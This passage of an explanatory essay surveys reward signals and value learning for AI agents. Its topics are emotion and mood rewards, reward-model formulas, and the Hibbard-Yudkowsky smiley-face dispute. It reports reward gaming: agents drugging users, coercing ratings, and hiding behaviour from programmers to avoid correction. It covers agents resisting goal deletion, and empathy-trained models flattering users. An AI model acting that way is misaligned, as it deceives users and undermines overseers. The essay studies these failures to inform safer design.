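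A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. The volunteers were watching only the agent, whereas someone at home might be frowning at a crossword. Their pay also tied their reactions to money, so the network learned what people look like when they gain or lose a small amount. It might not distinguish a mourner's face from that of someone who has just lost five points. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a machine adapts to their reactions can fake them.

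Brain signals are probably harder to fake. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a decoder turned people's neural responses into a reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than with a sparse reward, which comes only at rare moments such as success, and about as well as with a frequent reward hand-designed by engineers. The method is useful when nobody wants to write a reward, but the experiment used a task for which engineers could write one.

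### Judgements of pleasantness

Learning from faces requires someone to watch the agent while it learns. It takes less work to have people judge situations in advance and train a model on their judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements. Its utilitarianism part contains pairs of short written scenarios, with a human judgement of which is more pleasant for the person living through it. An invented example is "I had soup for lunch" and "I had soup for lunch and burnt my tongue". A language model scores each scenario and is trained to score the more pleasant one higher. The best model at the time ordered about four fifths of ordinary test pairs correctly, and about two thirds of a harder set.

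For *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and others collected people's emotional responses to more than 60,000 videos, along with judgements of which videos were more pleasant. They found that models built mainly to recognise actions could learn to predict both, though with room for improvement.

Both datasets measure a situation by how pleasant it is, so the funeral would score badly in either. The video data also records the viewer's pleasure rather than that of the people on screen, so a video of a man falling into a pond could score well even if he didn't enjoy the fall.

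More recent systems use general language models as judges. The reward in *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train a companion chatbot, is the sum of two scores from such judges, one for empathy and one for how human the conversation feels. A high score for feeling human can therefore make up for a low score for empathy. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that judges usually apply one fixed list of criteria throughout a conversation, although the same person may want reassurance first, then understanding, and later practical advice.

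### How comparisons become a reward model

The usual way to learn a score from comparisons, in ETHICS and in the reward models behind chatbots, is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose one of the company's nurses compares two of the woman's days. The network gives the funeral day a score of 1.2 and the comedy day 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that the nurse will prefer the funeral day. The loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the nurse's choice. It is 0.31 if she picks the funeral day and 1.31 if she picks the comedy day.

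Training then raises the chosen day's score and lowers the other's. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the network had given to the option she rejected, which is 0.27 if her choice was expected and 0.73 if it was surprising. After many comparisons, engineers typically stop updating the network and use its scores as the reward.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. The training took about 900 comparisons. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the engineers split each ranking into pairs. The raters agreed only about 73% of the time.

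The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward model can learn that one day was better than another without learning whether either was good. Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If six nurses in ten slightly prefer the comedy day and the other four are horrified by it, the network scores the comedy day about 0.4 higher. An agent that optimises hard for such a model's scores eventually exploits the model's errors.

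### Simulated people with moods

A person's mood develops over a whole conversation. Putting real people in distress through thousands of conversations with a half-trained model would be slow and rather cruel. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to simulate the person, with 500 profiles that each specify a personality, background, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how that person would feel, updates a mood score between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

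The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on this reward. Its score on a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Its mathematics score barely changed.

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator works out each change in the user's mood by following fixed reasoning steps. This makes the score easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would feel the same. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the gains partly reflect skill at getting high scores from that model. The researchers offer evidence that the trained models learned more than tricks. Longer replies didn't explain the gains, and a language model acting as judge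 found improvement in five abilities, including insight into the user's main concern. But the trained models also praised users much more often, and the mood score rewards praise whether it is kind or merely flattering.

Models learned less well from stricter simulated users. When Wang and colleagues trained with more reserved users, who accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%, the best model scored 66.4 instead of 79.2. A version that answered without first writing out its reasoning scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. This is probably because a weak model rarely produces anything such users like, so it gets little to learn from.

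Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, track two quantities, how upset the simulated user is and how willing the user is to trust and engage with the model. Each scenario has a starting value, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure for both. The score for each quantity is

(final − start) / (success − start) if the user has moved towards success

−(final − start) / (failure − start) if the user has moved towards failure

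limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose a user starts at 80 for being upset, with success at 30, and ends at 55. That scores 0.5. If the same user's trust starts at 15, with failure at 0, and falls to 10, that scores −0.33. The average is about 0.08, so the model gets little credit for calming someone who now trusts it less.

Zhu and colleagues also reward each turn according to how the user's state changed. With this reward included, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 100 is full success. Without it, the score reached only −4.9. The trained model scored +16.6 when the users were simulated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of Qwen3-Max, the simulator used in training. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to a new simulator, but some of it was specific to Qwen3-Max.

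To compare simulators with people, Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 human judgements of which of two models had handled a scenario better. The human ranking of 15 models correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max and 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each correlation excludes the simulator's own model, because both simulators' rankings were biased towards their own model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro placed second when it played the users, tenth when Qwen3-Max did, and ninth in the human ranking.

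All 15 models scored below zero in scenes where they had to hold a boundary against a user's pressure, meaning the user ended up in a worse state than at the start. Zhu and colleagues blame rigid refusals and long, formulaic answers. Their standard for success was low enough to allow some remaining frustration. But even a good refusal can leave someone annoyed, and it is hard to tell a good refusal from a clumsy one using a mood score.

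In RLVER's profiles, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the share of such users set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged half the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted how often a model told a poster that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault.

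The original model did this for 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left the figure almost unchanged, and each additional ten percentage points of such users raised it by three to four points. The trained models still distinguished the two groups of posters about as well as before, but they sided with both groups more often, including people who explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong. The increase was 11 points for those people and 13 for people who made no request.

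The agent wasn't told which users wanted validation, so it changed its behaviour towards everyone. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the agent instead sided with nearly all the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and with fewer of the others. Standard tests for flattery and empathy barely detected the original change. The effect also remained, though somewhat weaker, when the reward came from a language model that rated the whole conversation without seeing the user's goal or mood score.

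These experiments used mainly one small model, simulated users, and language models to label the replies, so the size of the effect with real people is unknown. Two human annotators checked a sample of 150 replies and mostly agreed with the labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested six publicly released models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than the models they were built from to side with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers had registered a prediction in advance for two of the six, and it held for only one. A designer who decides to reward people's feelings still has to choose whose feelings to use, and even a minority's feelings can change how the agent treats everyone.

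### Measurements of the world

Silver and Sutton would extend their fitness agent's approach to other goals. The reward for an agent helping someone learn Spanish might be based on exam results, and the reward for one trying to limit global warming on measurements of carbon dioxide. People's reports can count too if they come from experience, as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it was tasty.

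The proposal has two levels, which a simple version of the home assistant can illustrate. Suppose its reward is

r = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × sleep score + w₃ × steps score

At the lower level, the agent looks for actions that raise r. At the upper level, the woman's reported satisfaction adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the assistant keeps urging her to walk on a sore knee, she complains and w₃ falls. (Silver and Sutton's neural network could combine the signals in more complicated ways than this sum.)

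The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks rewarding an observable signal would fail with a very capable agent. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) first considers rewards based on measurements. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, an agent can drug the user. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

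Adding human feedback doesn't remove the problem, in his view, because the feedback becomes one more number for the agent to raise. The agent can force the user to give good ratings, or alter people so that they show more happiness and less distress. Byrnes doubts that the two-level design helps. He calls the available combinations of signals a "100-dimensional snake pit". If they all reward something dangerous, even a clever method of choosing among them will choose something dangerous.

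Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as its effects appear. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward of a paperclip-making machine long before it turned the whole Earth into paperclips. They compare this to people revising one another's targets when they see someone gaming them, and admit that it guarantees nothing. On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver made a similar argument about human distress signals, adding that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

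Byrnes accepts that training an agent, watching what it does and fixing the reward function works today and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan around its programmers, because such an agent would see the fix as an obstacle and hide any behaviour that might prompt it. Some actions, such as an agent copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward function, also do their damage before a low reward can correct them.

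The disagreement is largely about whether bad effects will show up in the feedback before the agent can control it. For an assistant that can only make suggestions, Silver and Sutton's answer seems good enough for errors that annoy the user, because the woman will complain about the walks. Byrnes supports his claim about the snake pit with examples and a challenge to propose a reward function that he can't find a way to game, but he doesn't prove it, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists.

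But correction by satisfaction also fails when the user likes the error, and this can happen without force or great intelligence. The woman rated the comedy days highly, so if her satisfaction adjusts the weights, the assistant will move towards whatever produces more of them. The simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect on the models just by being pleased when someone agreed with them.

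By 2026, researchers had built parts of what Silver and Sutton describe. EIBench gives a reward after every turn based on how the reply changes the user's state, but its users are simulated and it takes no physical measurements. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* argues for a reward whose priorities change with the user's needs, though only within a conversation. Neither uses a person's satisfaction to adjust the weights on physical measurements, so neither tests the proposal's central claim. In December 2025, Byrnes was still calling for reward function design to become its own research field.

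The table below roughly compares the signals. "Ease of faking" covers both a person who fakes a signal and an agent that produces it without making anything better.

| Signal | Directness | Cost | Delay | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial reactions | A passing reaction, often ambiguous | A camera, and recordings to train on | Seconds | Easy, since people can act and agents can provoke smiles |
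| Brain signals | Closer to the reaction itself, but needs decoding | Special equipment for each person | Very short | Hard for the person, easier for an agent that can provoke the response |
| Judged pleasantness of scenes | An outsider's opinion of a text or film | Many judgements once, then little | None once the model is trained | Fairly easy, by presenting a scene attractively |
| Pairwise preferences | A rater's opinion, usually before anyone acts on the output | Many paid comparisons | None once the model is trained | Fairly easy, with answers that only look good |
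| A simulated user's mood | A language model's guess about a feeling | Computing time | One conversation | Easy, through praise and agreement |
| Physical measurements and exam results | Part of the outcome, but only the part that the instrument or exam covers | Low for a wearable device, higher for an exam | Minutes to years | Easy for a step counter, harder for a supervised exam |
| The user's reported satisfaction | The person's own view of what happened | A little of the user's time | Minutes to days | Easy, by pleasing or pressuring the user |

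## Learning the category of good states from examples

Whichever signal the company chooses, a program still has to learn from examples which readings mean a good day. In 2006, Hibbard's plan for a machine that recognises happiness started an argument about whether a program can learn this from examples.

### Hibbard's recogniser

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) first proposed the plan he repeated in 2002. A simple program learns to recognise happy people, and its frozen output becomes the reward of a much more capable machine. That machine also learns to predict how happy people will be, as investors' programs predict share prices, and acts on those predictions. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth. He wanted the machine to have no interests of its own. For example, it would gain reward when people wanted its company, so it would try to attract people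 without forcing itself on them.

He warns against using a single number, such as average happiness. For example, suppose eight people have a happiness of +5 and two have −5, so the average is 3. If the two unhappy people die and are no longer counted, the average rises to 5.

By 2006 he would accept an average under certain conditions. In an email on the definition of happiness, Hibbard (2006) proposed that a dead person count as maximally unhappy and that unhappiness weigh more than happiness. If −10 is the worst possible score, the two deaths now lower the average from 3 to 2, even before the extra weight on unhappiness. This removes the reason to kill, but gives the machine a reason to keep a dying woman alive at −9 against her written wishes, because her death would count as −10.

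It is hard to do without such a number. Even the mother Hibbard took as his model has to decide which outcome is better if she has one free evening and two unhappy children.

### The smiley-face dispute

In June 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He retold the story of the army network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. He then asked whether Hibbard's recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it did, a *superintelligence*, a machine far more capable than any human, might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

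In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that no person would be fooled by such a picture. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

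Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples and had little to do with the army's kind of network. A network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, could have made the same mistake. He added that while the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it can make enough to outweigh its programmers' frowns.

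Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. In a second reply, Yudkowsky (2006) said friendliness, and distinguished telling things apart from classifying them. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a human smile, because the images contain different pixels, but neither image contains a label that puts it in either class. Suppose a machine learns from three human smiles as positive examples and some dogs, cats and boats as negative ones, and is later shown a molecular smiley face. One rule groups it with the smiles and another groups it with the boats, and both rules agree with every label the machine has received. Yudkowsky added that if the army had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector from the same photographs, the programmers would have called the tank-detecting network stupid instead.

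### Counting the categories

A small case shows how many rules can fit a set of labels. Suppose the company describes each of the woman's days by four yes-or-no features: whether she smiled a lot, had company, slept well and watched comedy clips. There are then 2⁴ = 16 kinds of day. In machine learning, a *concept* is a rule that includes some kinds of thing and excludes the rest. Since a rule can include or exclude each of the 16 kinds, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts of a good day. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* gives the general formula:

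n yes-or-no features → 2ⁿ kinds of object → 2^(2ⁿ) concepts

Suppose the nurses label ten of the 16 kinds as good or not good. Each label halves the number of concepts that still fit, which leaves 2⁶ = 64, one for each way of labelling the other six kinds. Suppose one of those six is the comedy day, on which she smiled a lot, saw nobody, slept well and watched clips. That day is good under 32 of the remaining concepts and not good under the other 32, so the ten labels alone provide no information about whether it is good.

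Programs do learn from examples, so something else must narrow the choice. This is *inductive bias*, a learner's preference for some rules over others before it has seen any data. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a learner that considers only rules in which each feature either must have a particular value or doesn't matter. With four binary features, there are 3⁴ = 81 such rules, plus one that rejects everything.

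Suppose the nurses labelled all four kinds of day on which the woman smiled a lot in company, and called them good. They also labelled six of the eight kinds on which she smiled little, and called those not good. Only two of the 82 rules fit these ten labels:

- She smiled a lot.
- She smiled a lot and had company.

The bias has cut 64 candidates to two, but these two still differ on days when she smiles while alone. An assistant with a supply of comedy clips can produce any number of such days, and a learner that prefers shorter rules will classify them as good. Both rules also reject the funeral, where she had company but hardly smiled. The restricted learner can't represent a rule such as "she smiled a lot or had company", so if that were the correct rule, the learner couldn't find it from any number of labelled examples.

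For black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 in total), *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) concepts. A learner needs a strong bias to single out one of these concepts from any set of labelled examples, and its bias may differ from that of the people who labelled the images.

In his last message of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) gave a reply that this arithmetic doesn't refute. People also face a vast number of possible concepts, yet they agree on what a human being is well enough to understand one another. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people should learn to classify as they do wherever they agree with one another, and they agree about molecular smiley faces. In effect, Hibbard was claiming that a machine can acquire the human inductive bias, which is a reasonable claim that experiments can test.

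Consensus helps less when technology creates cases nobody has faced before. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over her life support. A machine could study pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether withdrawing that support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the considerations that divide people about her case did not affect the pictures' labels.

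### Letting human agreement define happiness

Hibbard had replaced the frozen recogniser two years before the exchange. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) proposes two processes that both keep learning. A recogniser learns to identify people and their happiness, and gains reward when the people it currently recognises agree with it. A second process learns how to act, and gains reward when people are happy according to the recogniser.

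This partly deals with the timing problem, because people can label a new case for this recogniser as soon as they see it, whereas a frozen one never gets new labels. If the home assistant started playing clips all afternoon, the nurses could tell it that this wasn't what they meant by a good day, and its definition would change.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, because agreement is also a category that the machine has to learn from examples. The machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. *Magical Categories* adds that the machine could mass-produce things it classifies as approving programmers and have them approve of hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

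Another weakness of the amended design is that the recogniser decides who counts as a person, and those people's agreement then confirms its decisions. If it wrongly classifies a talking doll as a person, the doll's responses help determine what counts as happiness. The design would be much safer if the machine had to show people each new kind of case before producing it in quantity, but neither reward requires this.

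### The right category can still be the wrong target

The smiley-face example combines two criticisms that need different answers. One is that the recogniser may learn the wrong category and accept drawings as smiles. The other is that smiles are the wrong thing to maximise, even if the recogniser identifies them perfectly.

*Magical Categories* separately criticises the choice of smiles as the target. Suppose the recogniser accepts every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile, and nothing else. It then makes no mistakes, like the home assistant's smile detector on the comedy day. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. A superintelligence could instead remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. More training pictures might teach a recogniser to reject drawings, but they wouldn't make smiling the right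 goal.

Hibbard answered that the machine should look for long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. Robin Lee Powell, another participant on the mailing list, objected that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't call that a satisfied life. He said they look for activity, love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and the machine would learn to look for the same things. Powell said he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas the machine would be guided only by what made them happy. Hibbard thought the machine would take people's statements into account because they are an important way of expressing emotion.

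In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) had already conceded, as he did again in his 2014 book, that the machine would modify people to raise its reward. People it had made easier to satisfy might really be satisfied, and the recogniser might classify them correctly, so the concession concerns the target. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiley faces, which he called moot now that he had admitted the true error. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) tried to remove the incentive by giving zero value to actions that change people's values in ways that raise the score.

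### What the examples leave out

Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* why an optimiser tends to ruin whatever its score omits. He describes possible outcomes by the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In almost everything people have experienced, such objects were about two metres tall and mattered morally. Hibbard's recogniser responds to the appearance of happiness, and its reward contains no information about size or moral worth.

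Suppose the machine has 7,000 kilograms of suitable material. It could support a hundred people weighing 70 kilograms each, or make seven million smiling dolls weighing one gram each. If the score counts smiling objects, the dolls score 70,000 times higher. The machine gives up large objects and moral worth only because they use material that could go into more smiles.

Soares compares this to linear programming, where the best solution always lies at a corner or along an edge of the permitted region. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. The comparison is loose, because most real scores aren't linear, and an omitted variable may stay where it is if changing it doesn't improve the score. The home assistant has no reason to repaint the woman's kitchen, but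 it has a reason to cut short her evening phone calls, because they make her sleep less.

In a footnote, Soares says that Hibbard has acknowledged this flaw, but this overstates what Hibbard conceded in 2012. Soares describes easily made mechanical figures that set off the recogniser, and Hibbard continued to reject a similar claim.

Designers can patch the score, but each patch closes one route, and the machine still tries to maximise the same count. If it would build mechanical figures, the designers can require real people. If it would then drug those people, they can forbid drugs. Soares expects the machine to move on to the nearest method they haven't forbidden, such as stimulating people's pleasure centres directly. Hibbard's conditions about averages and deaths were patches of this kind, and Yudkowsky dismissed them as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

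A designer can't list in advance every way an agent might meet its objective. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit on real hardware. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution nobody had thought to rule out. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator in a simulation that included only the features people considered relevant.

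For the home assistant, the company might add a microphone and reward the assistant when it picks up voices, so that lonely days score badly. The assistant could then earn the reward by leaving the television on. A second patch would probably be enough here, because the assistant can do only a few things and the company can watch it do them. Soares's objection is much stronger for a machine that can search far more possibilities than its designers can imagine.

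He considers learning from examples more promising than writing the score by hand. Nobody can write down exactly what a cat looks like, yet programs learn to recognise cats. But a learner of values has to classify whole outcomes, and its designers might not think to include the examples that matter. Suppose they show it happy people, labelled good, and people in pointless suffering, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. To exclude it, someone would have needed to include a mechanical figure that imitates happiness and label it worthless. This might seem too obvious to mention. (The labels must also go on referring to the right things when the machine changes its model of the world.)

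Soares therefore wants the learner to notice which features its examples leave open and ask about them. The two remaining rules for the woman's days disagree only about days when she smiles alone, so one question about such a day settles which is right. A real learner has far more to ask about. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after its programmers have lost interest. If a thousand features were open and the programmers answered ten questions a day, a learner asking in random order would take about 50 days on average to reach any particular feature.

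A machine with a good model of people might already have enough information to infer that people care more about brains than breezes. Soares suggests using such a model to decide which questions matter, or to infer people's preferences directly. The designers would then have to specify how to extract preferences from the model, which he expects to be difficult too.

### What trained models have learned since

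Machine learning has since weakened part of Yudkowsky's case. Image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces without a list of what a face needs. Current language models can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person. They have learned from so much human writing that they generalise more like people than the army's network did, as Hibbard expected of capable machines. The molecular smiley face now looks like a poor guess at the mistakes such a learner would make.

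*Magical Categories* also ridiculed the idea that a neural network could learn to produce winning chess moves from examples of winning and losing sequences. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by training a network on games it played against itself, combined with a search through possible moves. But unlike a good day, a win in chess is defined by exact rules, so every new game came with a correct label, however strange the position.

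Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that it is easier for a model to recognise typical cases than to stay accurate on inputs chosen for their high scores. An image generator is trained to produce faces like those in its training data. A program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest can produce a pattern that nobody would call a face. An agent that maximises a learned reward is doing the same kind of search.

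Understanding what people meant also doesn't make a machine pursue it. Soares draws an analogy to people, who understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong. A designer can respond by using the machine's understanding as the reward, roughly as developers do when they build a reward model from a language model. Researchers can then test how good that reward is.

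Reward models do fairly well on ordinary comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) tested them on mostly new prompts, each typically with one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The best models at the time chose correctly about three quarters of the time, but models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the benchmark's first version. Accuracy predicted fairly well how useful a model would be for picking the best of several answers. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, where the policy changes in response to the score.

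Small changes in wording can distort these scores. *reWordBench* (Wu et al., 2025) rewrote the inputs of existing tests in ways that kept their meaning or left the better answer unchanged. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some did significantly worse than chance on certain rewrites. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, which suggests that ordinary training hadn't taught it to ignore the wording.

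In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) tested for spurious features such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using pairs of answers in which one exaggerated the feature. The models preferred the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of cases, and disagreed with the majority of human judges in about 40%. Adding training examples in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one reduced disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. These are the missing negative examples that Soares had in mind, but most of the error remained after they were added, even though the researchers knew which features to look for.

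Some studies have searched directly for high scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values (a token is a word or part of a word). Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently. They overrated common words, and their rankings depended on how the question was phrased. Some also gave low scores to the names of certain groups of people. The researchers suggest that training against harmful answers may have caused this, presumably because such names often appear in hateful text. A model that penalises the name instead of the hatred has made the same kind of mistake as the network in the tank story.

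A 2026 study by several of the same researchers, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provides good evidence that labels alone don't determine what a model learns. Reward models built from Meta's Llama language models favoured words about agency, such as "freedom" and "achievement", while those built from Google's Gemma models favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friendship". The difference persisted when the researchers trained both on the same preference data with the same procedure.

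Both sets of values are recognisably human, and neither resembles a preference for molecular smiley faces. But if the company trained two reward models on the same nurses' choices, one might favour the woman's independence and the other her time with her family. The company could compare their scores to find which days to ask the nurses about. This wouldn't reveal an error both models share, such as rewarding flattery.

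## Keeping the agent uncertain about what is good

If two reward models trained on the same nurses' choices disagree about what makes the woman's days good, the company could pick one, or it could have the assistant give each a probability and revise the probabilities as it learns more. With the second approach, the assistant treats smiles, ratings and even the company's own formula as evidence about what is good for her, which it doesn't yet know. It treats every signal the way one treats pleasure when pleasure counts only as evidence of what is good.

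### Goals that can be mistaken

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) begins with an agent that is certain of its goals. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, but only two if it lets them go ahead. The agent judges both futures by its current goals, so it stops the programmers even if it has no survival instinct.

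His remedy is for the agent to treat its description of its goal as a hypothesis. The goal is whatever "Friendliness" (his word for behaviour that benefits people) refers to, and the agent's current description of it may be wrong. A correction from the programmers therefore gives the agent information about the goal it already has. If an outcome has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the outcome has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This discount doesn't affect most choices, because it applies equally to every option. It matters when an action would stop the agent from learning more, because the agent would lose the chance to correct its description, which has a 10% chance of being wrong.

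Yudkowsky works through an example of such learning. An agent is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. If it is, the programmers will say so 80% of the time and will call it unFriendly only once in 10,000 times. If it isn't, they will object 90% of the time and mistakenly approve 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, approval raises the agent's confidence to

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 99.86%

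If the programmers object, the agent's probability that the action is good falls to 0.1%. If they stay silent, it rises slightly, to 95.24%, because these programmers speak up more reliably about bad actions than about good ones.

He also warns that calling a number a probability doesn't make it one. Suppose the assistant gives more weight to "conversation is good" whenever a nurse presses a button. If the number is only a weight, the assistant's real goal is whatever the button adjusts, and it has the same reasons as any other agent to try to control the button. The number is a probability only if the assistant treats the press as a report about something outside itself that pressing the button can't change.

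The agent trusts the programmers because the programmers told it that they are reliable. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular, but thinks it does no harm if the claim is true. If the programmers call 100 statements 95% likely and 95 prove correct, the agent was right to believe them. This is a good answer for statements the agent can check, but a weaker one for statements about what is good, because the agent may have only the programmers' own judgement to check them against.

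### A pool of possible utility functions

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) put the idea into a formula. He objected that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. His agent instead has a pool of *utility functions*, each of which scores entire courses of events. It chooses the action with the highest value according to

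value(action) = Σₕ P(h | past, action) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, including the future, and U is one of the utility functions in the pool. The second sum averages the scores that all the utility functions give a history, weighting each function by its probability given that history. The first sum then averages these averages over the histories that might follow the action.

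Dewey's formula uses the probabilities the agent would have after each history, instead of the ones it has now. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery scores 10, a wrong one scores 0, and checking where the person is subtracts 1. If the drone scored every future with its current probabilities, each destination would score 5 whatever it found out, so checking would only lower the score to 4. Under Dewey's formula, the drone expects to know the right destination after checking, so checking first scores 10 − 1 = 9.

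Dewey's formula does not specify which utility functions go into the pool or how experience should change their probabilities. Later researchers have proposed more specific ways to update the probabilities.

### Treating the designer's score as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy the better it would make the agent behave there, judged by her true reward:

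P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 1, she is about 7.4 times as likely to choose one proxy as another whose behaviour is worth two points less. If β is 0, she chooses at random, so the agent learns nothing from her choice.

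The agent works backwards from this. It plans in the training environment using the proxy and records how it would behave. For each candidate true reward, it compares that behaviour's score with the scores of the behaviour other proxies would have produced. This comparison gives a probability, which the agent multiplies by the candidate's prior probability. The comparison takes a lot of computation because the agent must solve a separate planning problem for every alternative proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

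Suppose the company wrote its smile score before the home assistant had any comedy clips, when the woman smiled mostly around other people. A reward for smiles and a reward for time with other people would both have led the assistant to arrange visits. V is therefore the same whether the company cared about smiles or about time with other people, and its choice to write "smiles" shouldn't change the assistant's odds between the two. An assistant that reasons this way has no grounds for trusting the high score that an afternoon of clips would get.

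Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where a robot had to reach a target and prefer dirt to grass. The designer forgot about lava, which was absent from the training map but covered about 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that inferred the designer's wishes mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but in testing one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the inferring robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

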